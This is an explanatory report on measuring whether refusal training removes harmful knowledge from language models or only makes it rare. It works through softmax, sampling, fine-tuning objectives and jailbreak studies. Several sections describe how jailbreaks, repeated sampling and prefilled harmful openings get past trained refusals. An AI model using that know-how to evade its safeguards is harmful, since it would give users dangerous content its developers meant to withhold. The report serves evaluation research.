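# Does refusal training remove harmful capabilities or only make them improbable? How to measure the difference

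## How language models assign probability to text, and what refusal training is

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities it computes. Developers first train it to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and call the result the base model. The base model learns from whatever those documents contain, which can include material that would help someone cause harm. Developers therefore train it further to decline harmful requests, a step called refusal training. This step may remove the harmful knowledge from the model or only make the model unlikely to express it.

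Suppose, as a harmless example, that a developer trains a model to refuse requests for a lasagne recipe. A tester sends the same request a thousand times and gets a thousand refusals. On the next try, with nothing changed, the model writes a recipe. If the recipe works, the model still had it, or had enough knowledge of cooking to reconstruct it, and the training had only made it rare. If the recipe is a jumble of wrong quantities, the training may have removed the knowledge, or the model may never have had it, and the model has only failed to refuse. The thousand refusals alone can't distinguish these cases. To interpret them, we first need to know why the model's responses to the same request vary.

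### From scores to probabilities

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary that may have 50,000 entries or more. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) describes the computation for a single step. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. It multiplies that list by a matrix with one row for every token, which yields one score, or logit, per token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

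P(v) = exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(u)), where s is the score and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, with scores 3, 2 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 28.5. Dividing each by this total gives a probability of 70.5% for a, 25.9% for b and 3.5% for c. Only the gaps between the scores matter, so adding ten to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged.

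The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation, until it picks a special token that marks the end. The whole text generated in answer to a prompt is a completion. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it, as Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, write it:

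P(completion | prompt) = P(first token | prompt) × P(second token | prompt, first token) × …

The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as a text gets longer. If the model in the lasagne case gives a probability of 0.001 to an opening token that leads into a recipe, and 0.9 to each of the 199 tokens that follow in one particular wording, that exact recipe has a probability below one in a trillion. But the tester cares about how often the model produces a recipe in any wording. That depends on the sum of the probabilities of all completions that contain one, which could still be close to one in a thousand.

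For such a sum to make sense, the probabilities of all possible completions must add up to 1. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) defines a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings, and gives an example where a token-by-token rule fails to produce one. The example has two symbols, a and b, and b can only be followed by another b. Once b appears, the text never ends, so the probabilities of the finite strings add up to less than 1. Real services avoid this problem with a length limit. Every run then stops, and text cut off at the limit also counts as a completion.

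### Why no text has probability zero

The exponential of any number is positive. The softmax therefore gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, at every step, and a product of positive numbers is positive. Any string within the length limit, sensible or not, has some chance of appearing when the program samples from the full softmax distribution. (Computer arithmetic can round an extremely small value down to zero, but that is a property of the number format.)

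Training pushes the model to give every word at least a little probability. As Hewitt, Manning and Liang explain, the penalty for a word that occurs is −log P(word), which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A model that ruled out a word would therefore incur a huge penalty if that word appeared. Hewitt and colleagues describe the result as a mixture of the true distribution of language, which gets most of the weight, and something close to a uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

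Removal of knowledge can't be defined as the matching text having probability zero, because the full softmax gives every text a positive probability. A positive probability also doesn't show that the model has the knowledge. A program that picked uniformly from 50,000 tokens would produce any given 200-token lasagne recipe with a probability of about 1 in 10^940, even though it contains no information about cooking. The range between that figure and one in a thousand is immense, so the size of the probability matters, as does the quality of the text the model produces.

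### Decoding settings

The softmax supplies probabilities, and a separate rule, the decoding method, uses them to pick the token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same completion every time. A tester who sent the lasagne request a thousand times would learn no more than from sending it once.

The alternative is to sample. A setting called the temperature, τ, divides every score before the softmax, so that exp(s(v)) becomes exp(s(v)/τ). A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores and concentrates probability on the favourites; a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and feeds the tail. Two further methods cut the tail off. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, ranks the tokens and keeps the smallest leading group whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set every other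 token to exactly zero and rescale the survivors so that they sum to 1. Here is what each does to the three-token example:

| Setting | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, full softmax | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Temperature 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.9 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0 |
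| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Changing the temperature never reduces a token's probability to zero, however small the values in the last column get, but truncation does. Finlayson and colleagues point out that greedy decoding is the extreme case of truncation, because it removes every token but one.

Researchers devised truncation because sampling from the full distribution occasionally picks an absurd word, and the text after it tends to become incoherent. But truncation can also remove reasonable words. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 keeps "is" and discards every other continuation, including "was".

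Truncation also works one token at a time. A 200-token text in which every token had a probability of one half would have a total probability of about 6 in 10^61, but top-p sampling at 0.95 could still produce it. A much more probable text can become impossible because one of its tokens falls outside the allowed group. In the lasagne example, if an opening token had a probability of 0.001 and refusal openings shared the other 0.999, that token would usually be cut, and no recipe beginning with it could be produced. The weights, which are the numbers that make up the network, would not have changed, so a measured rate of harmful answers depends on the decoding settings as well as the model.

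### The forms refusal training takes

Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning, or further training of a model that has already learned to predict text, and it changes the model's weights. Developers usually train the model first on examples, then with some signal of which completions are better.

In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect harmful prompts, pair each with a suitable refusal, and adjust the weights to minimise −log P(refusal | prompt). By the product rule, this loss is a sum with one term for each token of the refusal. It has no term for the recipe, but the recipe becomes less probable because the probabilities of all completions sum to 1 and training raises the probability of the refusal.

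In reward-based training, the model generates completions, a scorer rates them, and the training makes high-scoring completions more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, a second network trained on people's judgements of which of two completions is better. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) reviews earlier methods and lists variants that differ mainly in where the score comes from. AI feedback replaces much of the human labelling with critiques written by a model. Rule-based rewards break a written policy into clauses and score the completion against them. Any scorer can give low scores only to completions the model produces during training, and these will seldom include one that turns up once in a million samples.

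Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It takes pairs of completions to the same prompt x, of which one was the preferred one, here a refusal y⁺ over a recipe y⁻, and minimises

−log σ( β × [ log( P(y⁺|x) / P₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( P(y⁻|x) / P₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

P₀ is the model before this stage, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to P₀. This time the formula includes the recipe's probability, but only in comparison with the refusal's. The loss falls when the ratio of the refusal's probability to the recipe's rises relative to its value under P₀.

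OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment for its reasoning models o1 and o3, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers add the safety policy to a prompt, let a model reason about the policy and respond, and have a second model filter out unsafe answers. They then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune a model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy without seeing it in the prompt.

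All of these can treat the decision as a binary one about the request: comply or decline. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this is a poor fit for questions with both innocent and harmful uses, where a general answer would be fine and a detailed one would not. Their alternative, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, scores the output. The supervised stage teaches three kinds of response: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays at a high level and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers the user something else. In the reinforcement stage one reward model rates how well the completion keeps to the policy, s, and another rates how helpful it is, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

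r = h × s

To illustrate with invented scores, a full answer to a forbidden question might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer that breaks no rule might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Yuan and colleagues reserve the term "refusal training" for the older, binary approach. From here on, this report uses it for any fine-tuning, by examples or by reward, that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, including safe-completion training. The difference between the two approaches still matters for measurement, because when a model can answer in part, counting refusals no longer measures how much it gave away. A person or a classifier has to assess the completion itself.

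Each of these objectives acts on which completions are likely, and none contains a term for what the model knows. The weight changes they produce might still damage the stored knowledge, and whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

### Filters outside the model

A company that runs a model as a service usually also adds a filter, a separate program, often a classifier, that reads the request or the completion and can block it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists both refusals trained into the model and system-level safety classifiers, backed by offline detection of misuse. Unlike refusal training, a filter doesn't change the probabilities the model computes, only what reaches the user. If a model gives a harmful completion once in a thousand tries and a filter catches 99% of those, users see one in a hundred thousand tries, but the model's own rate is still one in a thousand.

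Anthropic's June 2026 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable has classifiers, described as "separate AI systems", that detect requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology and pass them to a less capable model. Mythos, which is for approved organisations, has some of these safeguards lifted. The November upgrade kept this arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A tester who saw only Fable's replies on a blocked topic would learn about the classifiers and the substitute model, but almost nothing about what Fable's weights contain. Anyone measuring the effect of training therefore needs to switch the filters off first. The safety benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) do this by testing the model without its system-level safeguards.

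The distinction between deleting knowledge and making it improbable matters more to some developers than to others. A developer who releases a model's weights gives up control of the filters, the decoding settings and any later training, so anyone who downloads the weights also gets the knowledge that was only made improbable. A company that serves a billion queries a day keeps that control, but if one query in ten thousand asks for forbidden content and the model answers one in a thousand of those requests, it produces a hundred such answers a day before any filtering. A developer who says that a model has unlearned something, meaning that it now behaves as if it had never seen the data, is making a claim about the model's knowledge that no number of refusals can establish.

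## Stating the claim: removal and suppression as testable hypotheses

The full softmax gives every text some probability, so testing whether a model has kept a recipe requires knowing how probable the recipe would be under a model without that knowledge.

### The comparison model

A comparison model is one trained without the material in question. Ideally, it matches the tested model in size, design and all other training, including refusal training.

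Suppose the lasagne recipe belongs to one restaurant and differs from the usual recipes in several details. The comparison model has seen thousands of other lasagne recipes but not this one. It will still get some details right because most lasagnes have a lot in common, and a few more by luck. Hints in the prompt will help both models. If the tested model does no better than the comparison model, its answers are no evidence that it kept anything from the restaurant's recipe. If it does much better, it must have kept something.

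Training a second large model is expensive, so testers often use a simpler comparison. Some use models trained on filtered data or, in tests of unlearning, models retrained from the start without certain documents. For multiple-choice questions, the simplest baseline is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options. That baseline is too low if general knowledge is enough to rule out some options.

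Even this crude baseline can change how we interpret a result. *Confusion is the Final Barrier* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on knowledge relevant to three kinds of crime. The models scored between 62% and 67% on true-or-false questions, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers also asked four-option questions three times each, with the options in a different order each time. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right all three times on 55% of these questions. When one right answer in three was enough, the four models scored 82% to 84%, and the researchers concluded that the models had considerable latent knowledge. But guessing would produce most of GPT-4o's increase. A model that knew 54% of the answers and guessed independently on the rest would be right all three times on 55% of the questions, and at least once on 81%.

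### Answer rate and accuracy

A model gives away forbidden knowledge only if it attempts an answer and the attempt is right. The probability of this is a product:

P(correct harmful answer) = answer rate × accuracy given an answer

The answer rate is the probability that the model attempts an answer instead of refusing. Accuracy given an answer is the probability that an attempted answer is correct and usable. The equation is the rule for conditional probability, so it holds for every model, regardless of what training did.

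Training suppresses a capability if the model answers less often but is just as accurate when it does answer. Training removes the capability if the model's accuracy when it answers falls to the comparison model's level. One round of training can do both, or do one completely and the other partly.

Both definitions require a measurement from before the training, because training can only remove or suppress a capability the model already had. With harmful material, the model may never have had it. When Yan and colleagues asked their models open questions about criminal methods, the answers contained only 17% to 28% of the expected keywords on average.

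Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions about the restaurant's recipe correctly. Developers then train them to refuse such questions, using a different method for each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | 0.1% | 50% |
| Accuracy given an answer | 70% | 25% |
| P(correct answer) | 0.0007 | 0.125 |
| Correct answers per 100,000 requests | 70 | 12,500 |

Model A kept the knowledge, although model B gives almost 180 times as many correct answers. When model A answers, it is still right 70% of the time, so the training only suppressed its answers. Model B answers freely, but its 12,500 correct answers come mixed with 37,500 wrong ones, so a person would do just as well picking options at random.

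A score that combines the two factors can't distinguish these cases. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, devised a widely used score that does combine them, on the grounds that a model gives useful help only when it is both willing and able:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and a judge rates how specific and how convincing the completion is, with each rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A model that refuses nine times in ten and otherwise answers perfectly has an average score of 0.1, and so does a model that never refuses but whose answers always score 0.1. The average is a reasonable summary of how much help a user gets, but testing whether training removed a capability requires looking at the refusal rate and the quality of the answers separately.

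### Open-ended answers

Guessing works fairly well on multiple-choice questions but very badly on requests for instructions. Suppose the restaurant's recipe involves ten independent choices, such as which cheese to use and how long to cook the sauce, and each has twenty options. The probability of getting all ten right by guessing at random is (1/20)^10, or about 10^-13.

Suppose the tested model writes the correct recipe once in 100,000 completions. That rate, 10^-5, is a hundred million times the guessing rate, so it is strong evidence that the model contains some information about the recipe. The tester can conclude this without measuring the answer rate. The answer rate can't exceed 1, so accuracy given an answer must be at least 10^-5.

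The arithmetic can rule out blind guessing, but it can't show whether the model knows this recipe or only Italian cooking in general. A model with general knowledge wouldn't choose among all twenty options. If that knowledge narrowed each choice to three equally likely options, the probability of getting all ten right would be (1/3)^10, or about 1.7 × 10^-5, which is slightly more than the observed rate. The choices in a real recipe also depend on one another, so one right choice makes the next easier. Distinguishing knowledge of the recipe from general knowledge therefore requires a comparison model.

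### What to fix before the test

A tester who sets the criteria after reading the completions can make almost any result look like removal or suppression. A plan for the lasagne test might fix the following in advance:

| Choice | Plan for the lasagne test |
|---|---|
| Event | The completion sets out the restaurant's recipe |
| Usable | At least nine of the ten choices match the printed recipe |
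| Prompts | 200 requests, written before anyone sees a completion |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 1, full softmax, limit of 1,000 tokens, filters off |
| Sampling budget | 10,000 completions per prompt |
| Comparison model | The same model, trained without any page that contains the recipe |
| Threshold | Removal only if accuracy given an answer is at most two percentage points above the comparison model's, with 95% confidence |

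Small changes to these entries can matter a lot. If the tester accepts nine matches out of ten instead of requiring all ten, the blind guessing rate rises almost 200-fold, from 10^-13 to about 2 × 10^-11.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) specified several of these choices to study how often safety-trained models produce harmful completions. They sampled 10,000 completions at temperature 1 for each of 313 prompts, and counted a completion as harmful if a judge scored it at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a more efficient method, they also estimated much smaller probabilities, down to 5 × 10^-12 for one prompt. Their event was "judged harmful", which suits a study of how often users will see harmful text, but not always a study of what a model knows. For example, the prompt with the smallest estimate asked for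 ways to demean people, which any fluent model can write without special information. A test of removal needs an event that depends on facts a model could lack.

"Usable" also needs a careful definition, because judges often give high scores for an answer's style. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces the instructions for the judge that Souly and colleagues devised. The judge comments on any errors in the answer, but it scores only whether the answer is a refusal, how convincing it is and how specific it is, and it must give the higher score when in doubt. A confident recipe with precise but wrong quantities could therefore score very well.

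Yan and colleagues tested this weakness by replacing all the facts in harmful answers with fabrications while keeping the malicious tone. They tried five published sets of judging instructions, each with four models as the judge. With one set, the judges flagged 98% to 100% of the texts as successful harmful answers, although none contained any real information. Even the best set gave false alarms in up to 60% of cases, depending on the model. A likely reason is the lack of criteria specific to each question, which *GuidedBench* found in the evaluation systems of the 37 studies it reviewed. Anyone testing for removal can avoid the problem by writing an answer key for every prompt.

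The choice of prompts also affects the result. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that tests based only on a system's outputs are biased by how evaluators design the inputs. It adds that developers who know the test can change the model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Keeping some prompts secret until the test helps prevent this.

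The sampling budget has to be large enough to produce answers as well as refusals. Model A answers once in a thousand tries, so 10,000 completions would yield about ten answers. If seven of the ten were right, the tester could be fairly confident that the model wasn't guessing, since a guesser would get seven or more right only 0.35% of the time. With only three answers, a model with 70% accuracy would get at most one right 22% of the time, and might then be mistaken for a model that had lost the knowledge. The answers should also come from different questions with shuffled options, because a model without the knowledge may pick the same wrong option every time.

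This is why the threshold in the plan requires accuracy to be close to the comparison model's with a stated confidence. A weaker rule, which let the tester declare removal whenever the two models didn't differ significantly, would make removal easier to declare with a small sample, because almost no difference is significant with three answers.

### How good are the answers that escape refusal?

The decomposition is exact, but the model's accuracy on the questions it answers may be a poor measure of what it knows. Those answers could be garbled or come from an unusual set of questions.

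Suppose a test has 90 hard questions, which the model gets right 10% of the time, and 10 easy ones, which it gets right 90% of the time. If the model answers everything, it scores 18%. If training makes it refuse all the hard questions and none of the easy ones, its accuracy on the questions it answers rises to 90%, although its knowledge hasn't changed. Comparing accuracy question by question, with each question given the same weight before and after training, corrects for this.

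Garbled answers are harder to correct for, and researchers have documented them mostly in studies of jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to get past a model's refusals. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) describes completions that look like harmful answers but get the facts wrong, do the opposite of what the user asked, or are incoherent. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a jailbreak with a reported success rate of 43% against OpenAI's GPT-4 and found the outputs generally vacuous or incoherent. They also had people rate the harmfulness of 1,361 completions on a scale from 0 to 1. An automatic check based only on refusal phrases gave scores that were 0.48 higher on average than the human ratings.

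To test whether jailbreaks themselves make a model's answers worse, Souly and colleagues ran two experiments in which refusal couldn't affect the result. In one, they applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests and sent the altered requests to Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained away its refusals. In the other, they applied the same jailbreaks to harmless general-knowledge questions and sent those to GPT-4o. In both cases, the jailbreaks that got past the most refusals in other models tended to produce the worst answers.

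Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more precisely by making models refuse harmless subjects with known answers. In one set-up they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models, which are open models from Meta, on thousands of examples that paired questions on mathematics or biology with refusals. In another they simply instructed the models to refuse. They then used eight jailbreaks to obtain answers, and compared accuracy given an answer with the model's original accuracy:

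jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy given an answer) / original accuracy

The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. With one jailbreak, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 94% to about 8%, a relative loss of 91%. But the model could still do the mathematics. Its accuracy returned to the original level when the researchers countermanded the instruction to refuse, and most of it came back when they fine-tuned the model to answer again. A tester who had used only the worst jailbreak could have wrongly concluded that the model had lost the ability.

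This result makes low accuracy much weaker evidence than high accuracy. If a model gives correct answers well above the comparison model's rate, it has the knowledge. If it gives poor ones, the method of getting answers may have spoiled them. (The tax also ignores guessing. A model that originally scored 79% on four-option questions and fell to 25% would have a tax of only 68%, even though it now did no better than chance.)

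More recent models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models from Anthropic, where the researchers work. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% with the largest reasoning allowance, and only 2% under the strongest attack. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from size when they compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of jailbreaks. The most damaging ones in the Llama study had a second model reword the prompt, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test any of that kind.

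Zhu and colleagues used harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones and assumed that the losses would carry over. For each combination of jailbreak and test, they also tried ten ways of asking and reported the best score. This is sensible in a test of removal because it lowers the risk of mistaking a clumsy prompt for missing knowledge, but it also inflates the score by chance. On a test of 100 four-option questions, someone guessing at random in ten independent attempts would get a best score of about 32%, not 25%. The tester can correct for this by choosing the best way of asking on one set of questions and measuring accuracy on another, or by giving the comparison model the same ten attempts.

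All of these experiments on lost accuracy altered the prompt or the instructions around it. Repeating an unaltered request thousands of times avoids that possible cause of errors, although an answer obtained this way may begin with an improbable token and go wrong from there. Angell and colleagues used unaltered prompts and counted completions that a judge found specific and convincing enough. It is therefore unlikely that most of them were gibberish, but this doesn't show how many were correct.

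### Partial removal and rederived knowledge

Training may also reduce accuracy without bringing it all the way down to the comparison model's level. A simple way to express the result is the share of the original advantage that remains:

share retained = (accuracy after − comparison accuracy) / (accuracy before − comparison accuracy)

If accuracy falls from 70% to 40% and the comparison model scores 25%, the model has kept 15 points of its original 45-point lead, or one third. This could mean it still knows a third of the facts it used to know, or that it has become less reliable on all of them. Asking each question several times would help tell these apart.

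The share also depends on what counts as an answer. The restaurant's recipe again involves ten choices among twenty options each. If training reduces the model's accuracy on each choice from 95% to 70%, and guessing would score 5%, the model keeps 72% of its advantage over guessing. But if the choices are independent, its chance of getting all ten right falls from 60% to 3%, so by that measure it keeps only about 5%. The 5% figure matters more if a single mistake ruins the dish, and the 72% figure matters more if the user is a good cook who can spot and correct mistakes.

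General knowledge also blurs the distinction. If the recipe were an ordinary lasagne, a model trained without it could probably work it out from other recipes. The tested model might then match the comparison model exactly, which would count as removal, and still write a good recipe. Removal in this sense means that the model has lost whatever it gained from particular documents, though it may still be able to produce the answer.

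Reasoning helps much more on some subjects than on others. Zhu and colleagues measured how much more accurate their models were, before any jailbreak, when they reasoned instead of answering at once. The gain was one percentage point on biology questions from WMDP, a test designed as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and 25 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Since reasoning adds so little on questions like those in WMDP, a fall in accuracy there is mainly a sign of lost facts. On questions like those in GPQA Diamond, a model may lose a fact and still reason its way to the answer, so a tester should measure accuracy both with and without reasoning.

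## What refusal training changes in the distribution and in the network

For one common form of reward-based training, we can calculate how a perfectly trained model would behave, and the calculation predicts that harmful capabilities would be suppressed but not removed. Real training falls short of this ideal in several ways, so researchers have compared trained models directly with their base models, examining each token's probability and the network's weights and activity.

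### The ideal result of reward training

A model trained only to maximise its reward would become extremely repetitive. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that such training would move all the probability to the completion with the highest reward, or to several if they tied. Asked for a lasagne recipe, the model might always refuse in exactly the same words. To prevent this, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and maximise

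average reward − β × KL(P ‖ P₀)

P is the model in training, P₀ is the model before reward training, and β sets the weight of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ P₀) = Σ P(y) × log( P(y) / P₀(y) )

The sum runs over every possible completion y to the prompt. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

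Korbak and colleagues show that one distribution, P*, maximises this objective:

P*(y) = P₀(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for completion y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each completion's old probability by exp(r(y)/β), then rescales.

The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact version. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log( P*(y) / P₀(y) ) + β log Z. If we put this in place of the reward in the objective, the terms with P₀ cancel, and what remains is

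β log Z − β × KL(P ‖ P*)

Z doesn't depend on P, so training can raise this total only by reducing the divergence between P and P*. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when P equals P*. (The same rearrangement explains the DPO loss. The difference in reward between two completions equals β times the difference between their log-ratios, which is the quantity inside that loss.)

To see what happens to knowledge, compare two completions. Z cancels, which leaves

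P*(y₁) / P*(y₂) = P₀(y₁) / P₀(y₂) × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

If both completions get the same reward, the exponential is 1 and their relative probabilities don't change. Suppose 70% of the lasagne recipes a model writes are correct, and the scorer gives every recipe, right or wrong, a reward of 0. After training, the model will write far fewer recipes, but 70% of them will still be correct. This is pure suppression, because training lowers the answer rate without lowering accuracy given an answer.

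### How rare the answers become

Suppose that before reward training the model answers 30% of lasagne requests and refuses the other 70%. A refusal earns a reward of 1, a recipe earns 0, and β is 0.1. The odds of an answer start at 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, and training multiplies them by exp(−1/0.1), or about 4.5 × 10^-5. The new odds are about 1.9 × 10^-5. Odds this small are nearly equal to the probability, so the model writes a recipe in about one of every 51,000 samples.

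Changing β has an enormous effect:

| β | Factor applied to the odds | Answer rate | One answer in | Accuracy given an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 14% | 7 samples | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 5.5% | 18 samples | 70% |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 0.29% | 350 samples | 70% |
| 0.1 | 4.5 × 10^-5 | 1.9 × 10^-5 | 51,000 samples | 70% |
| 0.05 | 2.1 × 10^-9 | 8.8 × 10^-10 | 1.1 billion samples | 70% |

Someone who sampled the last model a million times would almost certainly see only refusals, although it would be just as good at lasagne as the first model. The answer rate never reaches zero. Lowering it always earns the same reward per unit of probability, but the penalty per unit grows without limit as the rate approaches zero, so at some point the added penalty exceeds the added reward.

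The result depends on the model already refusing some of the time. If the probability of refusal had started at one in a million, the same reward would have raised it only to about 2%. This is one reason to train on examples of refusals before using rewards. Base models refuse some requests even without that training, because the text they learn from includes people declining to help.

### When some answers score worse than others

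The prediction of pure suppression no longer holds if correct and incorrect recipes get different rewards. Suppose a garbled recipe gets 0.2 and a correct one gets 0, with β still at 0.1. Training then multiplies the ratio of correct to garbled recipes by exp(−2), and accuracy when the model answers falls from 70% to 24%, which would look like guessing on four-option questions.

The model would have lost none of its knowledge in this case, because it could favour wrong recipes over right ones only by telling them apart. With a reward gap of 0.3, accuracy would fall to 10%, which is far worse than guessing and would show that the knowledge remains. But if the gap happened to bring accuracy close to the comparison model's level, the knowledge would wrongly appear to have been removed. This risk is greatest for training that scores the content of an answer, such as the safe-completion method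 that OpenAI used for GPT-5, because a precise forbidden answer may score lower than a vague one.

### Where real training falls short of the ideal

The formula describes the best possible distribution, but Korbak and colleagues note that a network may be unable to represent it with any choice of weights, in which case training searches for the closest match. They also describe a stricter target, in which unacceptable texts have a probability of exactly zero and all others keep their relative probabilities. A network that uses the full softmax can approach this target but never reach it.

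Developers also stop training before it converges. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. If training stops partway, we have no reason to expect the model's answer rates to match those in the table above, even if we know β.

A more serious problem is that reward-based training scores only the completions the model produces. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) explains that a bad completion the model never samples can lose probability only indirectly, when other completions gain probability or when training against similar texts carries over to it. Once recipes are down to one in 51,000, even 10,000 completions sampled for the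 same request have less than a one-in-five chance of including one.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a test small enough that they could calculate the probabilities exactly. They trained DistilGPT2, a compact version of GPT-2, on a single prompt with completions of at most two tokens, and added up the probability of every completion that contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reward training cut this total quickly at first, but further training reduced it very little.

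### Changes concentrated in the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared two safety-trained models with their base models, token by token, to find where in a completion refusal training has its effect. They paired each of 330 harmful instructions with a harmful answer written by another model. They then gave each safety-trained model and its base model the instruction and the first part of the answer, and calculated the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities. They repeated this at each position to see how the difference changed along the answer.

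For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. By the product rule, the probability of a recipe is

P(recipe) = P(opening) × P(rest of the recipe | opening)

Shallow training mostly reduces the first factor. The quantities and cooking times depend on the second factor, which stays close to its value in the base model.

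Qi and colleagues found that refusals depended largely on their opening words. The safety-trained Llama began 96% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they started the Llama base model's replies with a short refusal phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85% to between 1% and 14%. The base models could already continue a refusal, so training only had to make them start one. But when the text already contained the beginning of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models went on to produce harmful content more than half the time.

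Even ideal training, as described by the reweighting formula, could produce shallow alignment. The formula also applies within the set of completions that share an opening. If every completion that begins with "Ingredients:" is a recipe, they all earn the same reward, and their relative probabilities shouldn't change. Training would then change only the probability of the opening.

Suppose the base model breaks off 1% of the recipes it starts and refuses instead, and the scorer gives these completions the full reward of 1. With β at 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of breaking off by about 22,000, so the model would abandon 99.6% of the recipes it started. The models Qi and colleagues tested behaved nothing like this. Either their base models almost never broke off a recipe, or training didn't get close to the ideal.

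Qi and colleagues' account of how shallow alignment arises supports the second explanation. People who write example refusals don't usually begin with the forbidden answer and then change their minds, so supervised training contains few examples of refusing partway through a reply. In reward-based training, the model soon starts nearly every reply to harmful requests with a refusal, so it rarely gets rewarded for stopping after it has begun to comply.

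### Why later tokens change so little

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a further explanation, based on how predictable text becomes once it has begun. After "I'm sorry, but I can't help", the base model already gives a high probability to the sort of words that continue a refusal. The paper calls this tendency to continue text the way it began "autoregressive consistency".

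In supervised training, a model learns less from tokens it already predicts well. The loss for a token is −log P(token), and the push on that token's score is 1 − P(token), so the push falls from 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 to 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove that if later tokens are almost certain, they have very little influence on the weights at the start of training, both in supervised fine-tuning and in DPO.

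To check the assumption, they measured the base models' next-token probabilities on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with one refusal and one harmful answer. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. But the later values were nearer 0.5 than 1, so the push at those positions was still around 0.5, which isn't small.

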